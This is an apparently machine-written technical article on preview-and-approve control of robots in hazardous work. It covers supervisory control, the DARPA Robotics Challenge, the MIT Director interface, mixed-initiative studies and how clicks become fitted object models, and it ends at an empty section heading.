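# Human approval of machine-planned robot motions in hazardous environments

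## What preview-and-approve control is

In preview-and-approve control, software plans a robot's motion, a remote operator watches a simulation of it, and the robot moves only after the operator accepts the plan. This suits work that is too dangerous for people to do by hand and that few people would leave to a machine alone, such as making a bomb safe or handling nuclear waste. It falls between direct teleoperation, in which the robot follows the operator's hand or joystick movements in real time, and full autonomy, in which the robot does the job unsupervised.

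### One cycle, from marking to moving

Suppose a one-armed robot stands in a contaminated room, and an operator in another building wants it to lift a metal canister off the floor. A laser scanner or depth camera on the robot measures distances to the surrounding surfaces and produces a large set of 3D points, called a point cloud. The operator sees these points on a screen and clicks on the ones that belong to the canister, and software fits a cylinder to them.

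The fitted cylinder is an object model, a virtual copy of the real object that includes its position, its orientation and the places where the robot can grip, push or turn it. The literature often calls such a model an affordance. *Director*, by Marion, Fallon and colleagues, describes the interface an MIT team used to operate a humanoid robot. It takes the term from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it to mean a feature of the surroundings that offers a possibility for action. The point cloud, the object models and the robot's pose together form the scene model, and the software has no other information about the room.

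Next the operator asks for a grasp. A motion planner, software that computes how the joints must move to reach a goal within given constraints, finds a path that brings the gripper to the side of the canister without bending any joint past its limit. The planner outputs a list of joint angles over time. Before the real robot moves, the screen plays the list as an animation, called the preview, in which a drawn robot reaches through the dots and closes its hand.

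The operator checks the preview for problems. The elbow may swing through a pipe, or the cylinder may sit a few centimetres beside the real canister, so that the hand would miss it. If the operator sees a problem, they reject the plan, then shift the object model or ask for another path. Otherwise they accept the plan and the real arm carries out the motion. Lifting the canister takes a second plan, preview and decision. In some systems the robot proposes the next motion without the operator first setting a goal pose (assisted planning), but the approval works the same way.

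An operator who approves a bad plan makes an error called a missed fault, and one who rejects a sound plan makes a false rejection. Some missed faults are hardly the operator's fault, because the preview shows the motion in a scene model that may differ from the actual room. If a hose lies behind the canister, out of the scanner's line of sight, the animation will look fine. Marion and colleagues write that operators review computed plans "to guarantee nominal operation under novel circumstances", but "guarantee" is too strong a word because the review covers only what the sensors and software have captured.

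### Why not steer the arm by hand

Direct teleoperation has a long and mostly successful record. *Telerobotics*, a handbook chapter by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016), traces it to Raymond Goertz, who in the 1940s and 1950s built manipulators for handling radioactive material from behind shielded walls. His first machines had on-off switches for each motor and were slow and awkward. He then coupled two matching arms mechanically, so that the far arm copied the near one and let the operator feel what it touched. The arms needed the same joints at both ends and an operator close by, and robots in the field rarely meet either condition.

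The first difficulty is controlling many joints at once. A gripper has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation, so the operator needs two joysticks or a special six-axis device just to place it. If the joystick sets speed, as it commonly does, reaching a position and holding it takes considerable effort, Niemeyer and colleagues note. Each arm of the MIT team's humanoid had seven joints, and the robot also had to keep its balance. A planner solves for all the joints at once, which a person with two joysticks cannot do.

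Depth is also hard to judge from a single camera image. The image may show the gripper overlapping the canister but gives little sign of whether the gripper is two centimetres in front or twenty. The operator can rotate a 3D scene drawn from measured points and see the gap from the side.

Radio links often carry too little data for an operator to steer a robot directly. IWL's *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals* reports that the one link that stayed open throughout the final of a 2015 robot competition had a capacity of 9,600 bits per second. An uncompressed greyscale picture of 640 by 480 pixels is about 2.5 million bits and would take more than four minutes to cross such a link. Compression might cut that to a few seconds, which is still too slow for guiding a moving hand. Sending a motion takes much less data. Thirty joint angles at 32 bits each make 960 bits, which the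 link could carry in a tenth of a second before overheads.

Another problem is round-trip delay, the time for a command to reach the robot and for its visible effect to return to the operator. Suppose the delay is six seconds and the gripper approaches the canister at five centimetres a second. If it touches too early, the operator sees the contact late, and the stop command reaches the robot at least six seconds after the touch. By then the arm has tried to push 30 centimetres further. The operator can make a small move and wait to see the result before moving again, but a reach of twenty small moves then requires two minutes of waiting. Niemeyer and colleagues judge that people cannot feasibly control the robot's movements directly when the delay is a few seconds or more.

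An operator can control a distant robot directly if the communication delay is short. In the ROKVISS experiment, the German Aerospace Center operated a robot on the outside of the International Space Station over a direct radio link with a delay of about 20 milliseconds, short enough for the operator on the ground to feel the forces on the arm. With a link like that, a good view and a simple arm, a skilled operator may well do better without a preview.

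### Why not leave it to the robot

Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, argues for keeping a person involved because a fault in any one of a robot's many components can spoil the whole performance, expert knowledge is hard to put into software, and the law barely covers robots that act on their own. The paper is a short review and doesn't support these arguments with measured failure rates. The case for approval can rest on the consequences of a single error, even if autonomy works well in general.

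Let $p$ be the chance that a plan is bad, $m$ the share of bad plans that the operator misses, $L$ the loss from carrying one out, and $c$ the average cost of the check, counting the operator's time and the delay from false rejections. If replacing a rejected bad plan costs little, approval is worth having when

$$p(1-m)L > c.$$

In a warehouse, $L$ may be a dented box, and the burden of checking can easily exceed the benefit. When the canister holds something that nobody can recover after a spill, $L$ is so large that the left side is still much larger than the right, even for a reliable planner with a small $p$. But as $m$ approaches one, the left side goes to zero however large the loss is, and the operator's approval only adds delay. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough independent checking, pushes $m$ toward one.

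### Approval and veto

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could divide the control of underwater vehicles and their arms, and introduced a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1, the person does everything up to handing the job over for execution. At levels 2 to 4, the computer lists options, suggests one or selects one, and the person chooses whether to act on it. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it selects an action, informs the person in time to stop it, and carries it out unless the person vetoes it. From level 7 upward, the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports afterwards.

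Preview-and-approve control belongs at level 5, although the operator usually picks the goal and the computer selects only the motion to reach it. Assisted planning fits that level better.

Levels 5 and 6 can both show the operator a planned motion and a button on the same screen, but they differ in what happens when the operator doesn't answer. Suppose the radio drops out for thirty seconds just as the preview starts, or the operator turns to talk to a colleague. At level 5 the arm stays where it is, whereas at level 6, with a ten-second window for the veto, the arm is already moving when the link comes back, and nobody has looked at the plan. The drawback of level 5 is idle time, since every silence stops the work. This is usually acceptable where the robot can safely hold still, but less obviously so for a vehicle drifting in a current, which somebody has to control just to keep it in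 place.

A single level describes one decision, and controlling a robot involves many. In the canister example, only the choice of path is at level 5. The person alone decides which object matters, and the motor controllers correct the arm many times a second without human approval.

### Blended commands and predictive displays

Two other techniques also combine a person, a computer and sometimes a drawn robot, and readers easily take them for the same thing.

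One is continuous blending. The operator moves a joystick, the computer guesses the goal and computes its own command, and the robot executes a mixture. In the simplest form the mixture is a weighted average,

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{person}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{machine}},$$

where $u$ is the velocity sent to the arm and $\alpha$ rises as the computer becomes surer of the goal. Niemeyer and colleagues describe a surgical version of shared control, in which the robot adds the measured motion of a beating heart to the surgeon's commands, so that the surgeon can work as if the heart were still.

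de Winter (2022) credits Sheridan and Verplank with first separating this kind of sharing, where person and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading, where one hands the task to the other. Preview-and-approve control is trading. Marion and colleagues make the same choice for their interface: a discrete set of actions, each of which either the computer or the person executes, with the operator deciding which. Under blending there is no finished plan to inspect, because the path depends on what the operator's hand does next. In return, the operator can correct the motion while it is under way. Someone who has approved a whole reach in advance has to stop it and start again.

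The other technique is the predictive display. *The phantom robot* (Bejczy, Kim and Venema, 1990) describes work on delay at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The researchers drew a computer-graphics copy of an industrial arm, the phantom, over the camera picture of the real one. The phantom obeyed the operator's controls at once, and the real arm followed the same path after the delay. In a preliminary experiment with a simple tapping task, the display significantly improved performance when the delay was long and the arm moved without touching anything. Because the picture was flat, the researchers concluded that general three-dimensional tasks would need two views or a stereoscopic one.

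A phantom robot and a preview can look identical, but a phantom shows live commands. *Predictive Display For Teleoperation With Delay* (Bejczy, Kim and Venema, 1992) describes a phantom that responds to control signals immediately, while the real image catches up later. An operator who sees the phantom's elbow pass through a pipe has already sent the command that will move the real elbow there, and a correction may not arrive in time. With a preview, the operator sees the whole motion before the robot is allowed to start it.

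The same graphics can serve both purposes. In *Graphics Simulation and Training Aids for Advanced Teleoperation*, Kim, Schenker and Bejczy used them during live operation, to train operators, and to plan motions and detect collisions beforehand, a use close to a preview.

### From supervisory control to the DARPA Robotics Challenge

The idea of giving a remote robot goals instead of movements comes from early research on delay in remote control. Niemeyer and colleagues date it to 1967, when William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan proposed supervisory control, modeled on a manager and a subordinate. The person gives high-level instructions and receives summaries, and the robot runs the fast control loops itself.

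ROTEX, a German robot that flew on the space shuttle Columbia in 1993, combined this idea with simulation. Communication with the robot had a round-trip delay of six to seven seconds, so operators on the ground worked with a simulation of the robot and its workspace that had no delay. They tested and adjusted each task in the simulation before uploading it. The real robot then carried out the task using its own sensors. This was more than twenty years before humanoid robots brought wider attention to rehearsing a task before committing to it.

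That attention came with the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency from 2012 to 2015. DARPA wanted human-supervised ground robots for disasters too dangerous for rescue workers. The robots had to carry out complex tasks in damaged places built for people, using ordinary tools and vehicles. DARPA also wanted people without robotics expertise to be able to supervise them over slow, delayed and intermittent connections.

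The organisers created those connections on purpose, cutting the bandwidth and adding delay for minutes at a time at the December 2013 trials. Gill Pratt, the programme manager, told Communications of the ACM that the better half of the teams had made substantial progress even then. He tightened the rules for the final. According to Robohub's *DARPA announces new challenges, teams and research goals for the DRC's finale*, he wanted teams to stop controlling individual joints remotely and to build interfaces around whole tasks, with little human guidance.

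The final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge took place in June 2015. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues, 2017) lists the eight tasks: drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, complete a surprise task (a plug or a switch), cross rubble or clear debris, and climb stairs.

Besides the slow permanent link, IWL describes a fast link of 300 million bits per second that opened for one second at a time between blackouts. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Announces Tasks for DRC Finals*, the blackouts lasted up to 30 seconds at the start of a run, then grew shorter and ended after about 45 minutes. The fast link could carry as much in one second as the slow link carried in almost nine hours. An operator could therefore receive a detailed scan, then have only the slow link for up to half a minute. Nobody can steer a robot's hand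 under those conditions, but they are well suited to planning against a stored scene model, watching the result on the local screen and sending back a short command.

The rules thus favoured this kind of control by design, so a team's success under them is weak evidence of how previews compare with a joystick over a good connection. *Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge* (Crowe, 2015) reported that only three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, and in DARPA's own account "robot after robot teetered and fell" (DARPA, 2015). Those results are eleven years old and reflect the machines of the time, but one of the causes still applies. Marion and colleagues point out that a motion which is stable as planned can fail when the robot touches something unexpected, and a preview cannot show that contact.

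### Rival names

The terminology is inconsistent. DARPA wrote of "supervised autonomy", while the MIT team that competed under its rules called its own method "shared autonomy". Marion and colleagues also list "adjustable autonomy", "sliding autonomy", "dynamic adaptive autonomy" and "mixed-initiative" planning as labels for related designs. "Teleautonomy" is another label. "Shared" is the most confusing of these words because "shared control" usually means systems that blend commands. A National Academies volume places "shared or traded control" in the middle of a range from direct control of every motion to nearly complete autonomy.

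Preview-and-approve control is one form of supervised autonomy in the broad sense of the term, which covers any arrangement in which a robot carries out parts of a task by itself under a person's supervision. Li divides supervised autonomy into four levels. At the lowest, a person sets a goal state and the robot adjusts itself to reach it. At the highest, the robot works as reliably as a human expert and consults people only when it judges that it needs to. A buyer or an inspector therefore can't tell from the term alone whether a robot waits for approval before it moves.

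## Dividing the work between operator and robot

A designer who has chosen preview and approval must still decide whether the operator or the robot sets the goal, finds the object, plans the motion and starts it. The designer must also decide who may change those assignments during the task.

The operator usually sets the goals, because they know why the robot is in the room. A scanner can't detect that one canister is leaking and the one beside it is empty. Software can reasonably set the goals when the job follows a known procedure. For example, once the robot's hand has reached a valve, the next goal is nearly always to grip it, so asking the operator only adds delay.

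It is harder to decide whether the operator or the robot should locate the object. An operator can recognise a half-hidden valve at a glance but is slow to align a virtual model with it. Software fits the model quickly and precisely, but sometimes to the wrong object. A common compromise is for the operator to indicate the approximate area, then check the software's fit.

Software should plan the motions because the robot has many joints, but the operator may know things that are missing from the scene model, such as that a pipe is hot or a shelf is about to give way. The operator therefore needs a way to constrain or replace a planned path.

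Under preview-and-approve control, the person starts the motion. The argument for letting software start it is speed. This is a strong argument for corrections needed within a fraction of a second, such as keeping balance, but a weak one for a reach towards a canister, which can wait.

Designers disagree most about whether the operator or the software should be able to change the division of work during a task. The operator may be too busy to notice that the robot needs help, while the software may take control at the wrong moment because it misinterprets the operator's actions.

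### Director's three paths and its task queue

Director, the MIT team's interface from the DARPA Robotics Challenge, gives the operator three ways to run a repeated cycle of scanning, fitting object models, planning and moving. In the supervised mode, software runs every stage while the operator watches and answers prompts. If the software fits a valve model a few centimetres off, the operator can correct the model by hand, or create a new one, and let the planner continue from there. When no object model helps, the operator sets a low-level goal, such as a hand position or the angle of one joint. After each motion, the operator can return to the supervised mode.

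Marion and colleagues use "teleoperation" for the low-level path, in which the operator sets a goal pose and some constraints and the planner still computes the motion. Their teleoperation results therefore don't measure direct joystick control.

The supervised path runs on a task queue, a list of small jobs of which only the top one is active. For picking up a drill, the jobs are roughly to fit the drill model, ask the operator to approve it, plan a reach, ask for approval of the plan, send the plan, wait for the arm to finish, and close the gripper. Each job returns success or failure. A failure pauses the queue and puts a message on the screen. When the queue resumes, the software retries the failed job from the beginning unless the operator has picked another one.

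Software can stop the work, but only the operator can reassign it between human and robot. The team gave the operator this power because a person may know something about the situation that the robot does not. Unexpected error messages take effort to read and understand, so the programmers tried to make them rare by adding a scheduled operator check where a job had often failed in practice. The check was usually a prompt to verify a fitted object model before the arm moved.

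A smooth demonstration hides the fact that this arrangement demands the most skill from the operator when something fails. Marion and colleagues meant the supervised path to be usable by anyone on the team, and an operator could guide the door-fitting software by clicking anywhere on the door in a camera image. Working around a failure, however, took training and knowledge of how the particular sequence ran. Someone who has only used the supervised path won't have that skill.

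The programmer who wrote the sequence also shares the work with the operator and the robot. Each new task took an experienced robotics programmer significant time, and sequences transferred poorly from one task to another. The team planned the footsteps for the rubble course beforehand because it knew the exact layout, which a bomb technician or a nuclear plant operator will rarely know.

### The competition record

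The MIT robot made two runs at the 2015 finals, one on each day. The table shows the plans that came from the automatic sequence, those the operator specified by hand, and the interruptions of the sequence.

| Task | Automatic plans, Day 1 | Manual plans, Day 1 | Automatic plans, Day 2 | Manual plans, Day 2 | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the vehicle | 6 | 0 | 9 | 0 | one, on Day 1 |
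| Door | 4 | 6 | 9 | 0 | one, on Day 1 |
| Valve | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | none |
| Drill | not attempted | – | 19 | 11 | one, on Day 2 |
| Surprise task | 4 | 12 | not attempted | – | none |
| Rubble | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | one, on Day 2 |
| Stairs | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | none |
| Total | 28 | 18 | 51 | 11 | two on each day |

Manual plans made up 39% of all plans on the first day and 18% on the second. All of them were for the door, the surprise task or the drill. On Day 1, the robot did the door task with an arm damaged in a fall. The surprise task was a lever that the operator pressed using manual goals, and the drill was the most complicated task on the course. The valve and the stairs needed no manual plans on either day.

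The counts understate the human share of the work. They leave out driving, which the operators did by direct teleoperation, and two footsteps that an operator chose by hand on the rubble on Day 2. They also leave out small corrections to object models, such as the operator's shifts of about a centimetre on the rubble and the stairs. The counts do not measure success either. The robot used 19 automatic plans in the drill task on Day 2 but failed to cut out the required piece of wall.

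People noticed the problem in all four interruptions. The software's failure checks never paused the queue during the competition, presumably in part because the programmers had already turned the failures they knew about into prompts. The remaining failures were ones nobody had foreseen, which are hard to write checks for.

Opening the door took 228 seconds longer on Day 1, when the operator had to intervene, than on Day 2. The software sequenced the walk through the door on both days, and those times differed by only one second. The damaged arm would have slowed any method of opening the door, so manual control does not account for the whole delay.

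### The valve trials

Two competition runs are too few for a comparison, as Marion and colleagues acknowledge, so they also ran trials in the laboratory. The robot had to walk up to a valve, grasp it and turn it, and the operator worked with one of four sets of features:

- manual goals for both walking and arm motion;
- an object model that the operator aligned by hand, with planners that worked from it;
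- the same planners, with software fitting the model;
- the same again, with the task queue stepping through the job, as at the finals.

One operator did ten runs with each set, in random order over three sessions. Completion times fell as the team added assistance, and they varied more with manual goals than with the full queue. The times appear only in a chart.

The trials are decent evidence that the features saved that operator time on that valve. We can infer little from them about a new operator, who might be slower at everything, or about a valve without a prewritten sequence. The results also don't include how often the operator approved a bad plan. Even the most manual version used the planner, so the trials can't show whether Director works better than a joystick.

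### Letting software change the division

Leaving every shift of control to the operator is a weakness because an operator who is talking on the radio, for example, may not notice that the robot has stalled. In *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) tested a mixed-initiative design, in which either the operator or the software could switch control. Their robot was a small wheeled vehicle with two modes, joystick driving and autonomous navigation.

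The software compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an idealised planner would have reached. It then smoothed the shortfall over time:

$$E_t = \alpha e_t + (1-\alpha)E_{t-1}.$$

Here $e_t$ is the current shortfall and $E_t$ is the running figure. With $\alpha = 0.06$, a brief dip barely changes $E_t$, but a long stall raises it. When $E_t$ reached about 0.07 metres per second, the software switched to the other mode, except when the robot was reversing, since the driver was probably backing out of a corner. The researchers had chosen these numbers by replaying earlier runs and looking for the values that best matched when people had switched modes themselves.

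In simulation, 16 people finished the course in 374 seconds on average with mixed initiative, where both they and the software could switch, and in 418 seconds when only they could. They also rated the mixed-initiative runs as less demanding. But they had done the human-only runs seven months earlier on the same course, so practice may explain part of the gain. The software initiated only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed-initiative run.

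The advantage disappeared in a test with a real robot. Twelve people searched part of a university building for stuffed animals that stood in for victims, and this time the researchers varied the order of the methods. Average times were 328 seconds with human-only switching, 350 with mixed initiative and 366 with the joystick alone. Human-only switching was significantly faster than the joystick, while mixed initiative did not differ significantly from either.

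Chiou and colleagues blame a "conflict for control". An operator would drive closer to a hazard sign to read it, the software would detect a lack of progress towards the set goal and take over, and the operator would take control back. Switches of control rose from about 9 to 15 per run. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer, but it may have stepped in more often for operators who were already struggling.

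These were driving tests, and the conflict could be worse with an arm. A vehicle loses a few seconds when control switches in a corridor, but an arm may drop what it is holding if control switches halfway through a grasp. Also, if the software can switch itself into autonomous motion, the robot can carry out a plan that the operator hasn't approved. Mixed initiative therefore fits preview-and-approve control only if the software can do no more than suggest a switch or stop the robot, and must then wait for the operator.

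### Robots that ask for help

A milder arrangement keeps the robot working by itself until its confidence falls, and then has it ask. Sidaoui, Daher and Asmar (2021), in *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework*, combined such requests with a right for the person to step in at any time. One of their test cases was a robot mapping a building. It tracked its own position through a set of weighted guesses, and its confidence measure was

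$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of guess $i$ and the weights add up to one. Fifty equally weighted guesses give a value of 50. If a single guess carries all the weight, the value is 1, and the robot is in effect relying on one guess that may be wrong. Below a threshold set by experiment, the robot stopped and asked the operator to confirm or correct its position.

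The share of usable maps rose from 57.4% in 54 runs without the operator's help to 100% in a much smaller set of runs with it. Yet the operator had to change the position in only 9.5% of the cases in which the robot asked. The rest needed only a confirmation, which can train the operator to confirm without looking. A stricter threshold for asking would spare the operator some of these requests, at the risk of missing a case that mattered.

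A designer must also decide what happens when nobody answers. The mapping robot waited if the question was about its position, because one position error distorts the whole map. If it couldn't reach a place it had been sent to, it asked for help and went on to the next place. In a second test, the software assembled jigsaw puzzles. If nobody answered within a time limit, it joined the doubtful pieces anyway, since the person could separate them later. That rule is sensible for a puzzle, but a robot arm following it would move unless the operator objected in time, and few motions around a bomb or a leaking drum are as easy to undo.

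Requests from the robot aren't enough on their own, because software can only flag uncertainty it can measure. A laser scanner whose beam passes through a glass wall gives no sign of trouble. The puzzle software based its confidence on how much texture a piece had, and it sometimes misplaced richly textured pieces without asking for help. In four extra puzzle tests, Sidaoui and colleagues let the person answer requests but not step in, and the results were worse than when the person could do both. They show this in pictures rather than scores, but it is consistent with Director's four interruptions, all of which began when an operator noticed something.

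*Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2025) describes an interface for rescue and inspection robots that combines several of these arrangements. Fabian and von Stryk first published the design in 2023 and developed it through years of robot competitions. The operator can supervise a whole mission, order single actions such as driving to a point, or steer with a gamepad. During a mission, the software may request input, for instance to confirm a possible victim. The operator can pause, skip a task or return to the previous one, but has to halt the mission to make a change the programmers did not provide for.

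Having several modes also caused errors. Fabian and von Stryk report minor collisions because an operator thought the gamepad was controlling the arm when it was controlling the wheels. They then added a separate manipulation mode with its own colour scheme. Director's human-only rule would not have prevented this mistake, since the operator had the authority to change modes but had lost track of which one was active.

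### How much motion one approval should cover

One approval can cover a single reach, a subtask such as picking up a canister, or the whole job of carrying it to a bin. Larger approvals interrupt the operator less often, but they commit the robot to motions based on older information.

Suppose each motion has a 3% chance of meeting something that the scene model got wrong, independently of the others. Approving one motion then carries a 3% risk of a surprise, and approving ten at once carries a risk of $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or about 26%. The total risk is the same if the operator approves the ten motions one by one, but the robot then stops after each, so the operator can catch a shifted canister before the next motion makes things worse. If each approval takes 15 seconds, approving the motions separately takes two and a quarter minutes longer than approving them together. The independence assumption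 makes long plans look better than they are, since a canister that has slipped in the gripper will probably spoil every motion that follows.

Senft, Hagenow and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation*, argue for plans of intermediate length. Their operators look around, build a short plan from actions such as "pull" or "loosen", send it to the robot, and look again. One of their test tasks was to find a particular drawer, open it, count the contents and close it. A single program for this task would need loops and conditions, and the robot would have to read labels and count unfamiliar objects. When the operator does the reading and counting, the robot only has to move its camera, pull and push.

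Eighteen engineering students tested three interfaces by operating a real robot arm over a video call with a delay of about one second. One interface took numerical coordinates for the gripper, another offered single actions on objects, and the third let students chain actions into a plan by drawing on the camera image. Each student had up to 15 minutes per interface. Both action-based interfaces led to higher task scores, lower workload and better usability ratings than the coordinate interface.

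Senft and colleagues found no significant difference between single actions and chained plans on any of those three measures. The students preferred the chained version, but it also let them set parameters graphically instead of with sliders, so the preference can't be attributed to the longer plans alone. The study is good evidence for approving actions rather than coordinates, and weaker evidence for approving several actions at once. The students saw each plan as marks on the image and a list of steps, which show less than an animation of the arm would. Some students sent actions that tripped the robot's safety locks, often through excessive force. The experimenters stopped the clock while they restarted the robot, so the measured times exclude the delays that would have mattered most in a hazardous room.

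For arm work, Director generally required approval for each planned motion, although in the drill sequence the gripper closed after the reach without another prompt. For walking on uneven ground, Marion and colleagues were confident enough in the robot's control to execute plans of eight to ten steps. Scanning again after every motion was slow, because one full laser scan took six seconds. The operator could run the queue one item at a time or let it run continuously.

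A workable rule is to end each approved stretch where the next motion depends on information available only after the previous one. For the canister, that means stopping after the approach, when the gripper camera has a close view, and again after the grip, to see whether the canister has moved. An irreversible step, such as a cut, should have its own approval even if the plan has gone perfectly up to that point.

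### Moving and waiting

The move-and-wait strategy is the fair baseline for judging planned motions over a delayed communication link. The operator makes a small move and checks the result before making the next, so the strategy needs no planner.

Take a round-trip delay of $d$ seconds and a grasp that needs 25 small corrections. Let each correction consist of one second of motion, the delay, and one second for the operator to judge the result. The total is

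$$T_{\text{wait}} = 25(2 + d).$$

Now let the operator do the same grasp with two approved motions, an approach and a final reach. Scanning and fitting the object model takes 20 seconds. For each motion, setting the goal, planning and watching the preview takes 25 seconds, and execution takes 8 seconds plus the delay:

$$T_{\text{plan}} = 20 + 2(33 + d) = 86 + 2d.$$

With a two-second delay, move-and-wait takes 100 seconds and planning takes 90. A single rejected plan would reverse the result, since another 25 seconds of planning and preview brings the planning total to 115. With a six-second delay, move-and-wait takes 200 seconds and planning takes 98. With a half-second delay, they take about 63 and 87 seconds. The two methods break even at a delay of roughly 1.6 seconds. These figures are invented, but in general each extra second of delay adds one second per correction under move-and-wait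 and only one second per approved motion under planning.

Small moves limit how far the arm can go wrong before the operator sees it, so a cautious operator may prefer them near a fragile object even when they are slower. However, they don't show in advance where the elbow will go, and 25 separate judgements give the operator many chances to make a mistake.

Direct teleoperation is the better choice when the delay is short, the view is good, and the job either consists of continuous correction or would take less time than preparing an object model. The MIT team chose it for driving the vehicle at the finals, where the rules guaranteed full bandwidth and the video arrived with little delay. One operator worked the throttle with a slider while another steered with a video-game wheel. Control can also pass from the robot to the operator within a single task. To open doors, Fabian and von Stryk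 had the robot move its gripper to a prepared pose by itself, and then the operator steered it onto the handle using the gripper's camera.

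## Telling the robot which object to act on

Before software can plan a reach, it must identify which surfaces around the robot belong to the object and locate the object in three dimensions. The operator usually points at a flat screen, so the software has to turn a click into a position in the room.

### From a click to a point in space

A camera image contains no distances. Each pixel corresponds to a straight line running from the camera into the room, and anything on that line would appear at the same spot in the picture. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring*, write such a line as

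$$\mathbf{r}(\lambda) = \mathbf{o} + \lambda\,\mathbf{d}, \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where $\mathbf{o}$ is the starting point, $\mathbf{d}$ the direction and $\lambda$ the distance along it. They use it for the direction in which a person is looking. It works equally well for a mouse click, with the camera as the starting point.

Suppose the operator clicks on the canister at a point 120 pixels to the right of the image centre and 60 pixels below it. The camera's focal length, which sets how widely the lines spread, is 600 pixels. For every metre ahead, the line through that point moves $120/600 = 0.2$ metres to the right and $60/600 = 0.1$ metres down. Written as (right, down, ahead), its points are $\lambda(0.2,\ 0.1,\ 1)$, where $\lambda$ is now the distance straight ahead.

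The scene model supplies the missing depth. If the scan shows the canister's front at 1.5 metres and a wall at 2.5 metres, the line meets the canister at (0.30, 0.15, 1.5) and the wall at (0.50, 0.25, 2.5). The software takes the first intersection, because the operator can't have seen the wall through the canister. *Manipulator Autonomy for EOD Robots*, by Johnston, Alberts and colleagues, describes a "click and go" function for bomb disposal arms that used this rule. The paper says the line is perpendicular to the view, which is true of a drawing without perspective, but a camera's lines fan out from the lens, as in the example.

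A click that is one pixel off moves the selected point on the canister by only 2.5 millimetres. At the canister's edge, the same error can make the line projected from the click miss the canister and hit the wall, putting the selected point a metre farther back. A gap in the scan has the same effect. Shiny metal sometimes gives the scanner no usable reading, so the line passes through a canister that is clearly visible in the camera picture. A marker at the selected point makes the mistake obvious once the operator rotates the scene.

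The operator can select a whole object, such as a canister, by outlining it in two views. An outline drawn from the front, 30 centimetres wide and 40 high, doesn't limit depth, so it selects a long shaft through the room. A second outline from the side, 30 centimetres deep, cuts the shaft down to a box. The operator can get the side view without a second camera by turning the scene model on the screen. But turning the model adds no measurements, so the back of the canister stays blank if the robot has scanned it only from the front.

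### Fitting a model to the points

In Director, the operator clicked two points on the camera image, one on each side of the valve. The software then searched the corresponding region of the point cloud and fitted a valve model. Marion and colleagues preferred clicks on the image because they required less precision than clicks on the point cloud.

A standard fitting method, random sample consensus, shows how much two clicks can save. Three points define a circle, so the software can pick three measured points at random, draw the circle through them and count how many other points lie close to it. It repeats this many times and keeps the circle with the most support. At least one draw must consist entirely of points on the valve's rim. If a share $w$ of all the points lies on the rim, the number of draws needed for a 99% chance of that is

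$$N = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-w^3)}.$$

If the rim makes up 1% of the points in a scan of the whole room, $N$ is about 4.6 million. If the clicks narrow the search to a region where half the points are on the rim, $N$ drops to 35. The smaller region also contains fewer round objects that the software could mistake for the valve.

Sometimes the task narrows the search. To get out of the vehicle at the 2015 finals, the MIT robot had to step off a small platform, and its body hid everything but the platform's front edge from the scanner. Because the robot was standing on the platform, the software kept only the points in a box one metre square and ten centimetres high around the feet. It picked out the outermost points, fitted a line to them by random sampling and placed a box-shaped model along that line. The method needs no clicks, but it depends on the robot standing where the programmer assumed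 it would be.

*An Architecture for Online Affordance-based Perception and Whole-body Planning* (Fallon, Kuindersma and colleagues, 2014) describes the team's earlier system, from the December 2013 trials. The operator gave an object's rough shape, position and tilt, and an optimiser adjusted these to match the scan. Each template had adjustable dimensions, so one cylinder template could represent cylinders of different sizes. The team had some success with fully automatic fitting but concentrated on assisted fitting because the trials, unlike an earlier simulated contest, did not penalise operator input, so their choice is weak evidence that a person was technically necessary.

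A template library covers only the objects that someone anticipated. Director's library held the competition's door handle, valve and drill, plus simple shapes such as boxes and cylinders. For anything else, the software grouped neighbouring points and wrapped each group in its convex hull, the shape a tightly stretched sheet would take around it. A convex hull is adequate for a brick, but it fills in the gap behind a bucket's handle, where the fingers need to go.

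### Grips that move with the object

An object model also stores frames. A frame is a position with a set of axes, fixed relative to the object, that indicates where the hand should be and how it should be turned. A canister might have an approach frame 20 centimetres from its side and a grip frame at its surface. Once the fit has placed the model, the software computes where each frame is in the room:

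$$\mathbf{g}_{\text{room}} = \mathbf{p} + R\,\mathbf{g},$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ is the object's position, $R$ its rotation, and $\mathbf{g}$ the stored position of the grip relative to the object. If the operator shifts the model by two centimetres, every frame shifts with it, and nobody has to set the grasp again.

The same formula carries an error in the fit through to the position of the hand. If a lever's grip is 20 centimetres from its pivot, a fit that is five degrees off puts the hand 1.7 centimetres from where it should be, even when the pivot is correctly placed. The error also reduces the clearance around the arm.

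The frames reach the motion planner as constraints. For the grip, the planner must find joint angles $q$ for which the hand's position $\mathbf{h}(q)$ satisfies

$$\lVert \mathbf{h}(q) - \mathbf{g}_{\text{room}} \rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, with a similar limit on the hand's orientation. Fallon and colleagues could make a constraint apply only during part of a motion, so a reach can pass through the approach frame and finish at the grip frame. To turn a valve, the operator rotated the valve model on the screen with a virtual hand attached to it, and the hand's path became the series of goals for the planner.

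The system's designers can store grasps they have already tried, so the operator doesn't have to invent one under pressure. How well a stored grasp works depends on how closely the template matches the real object. Even a valve that fits the template very well may be impossible to grip at the stored position if a chain runs through its spokes.

### NASA's affordance templates

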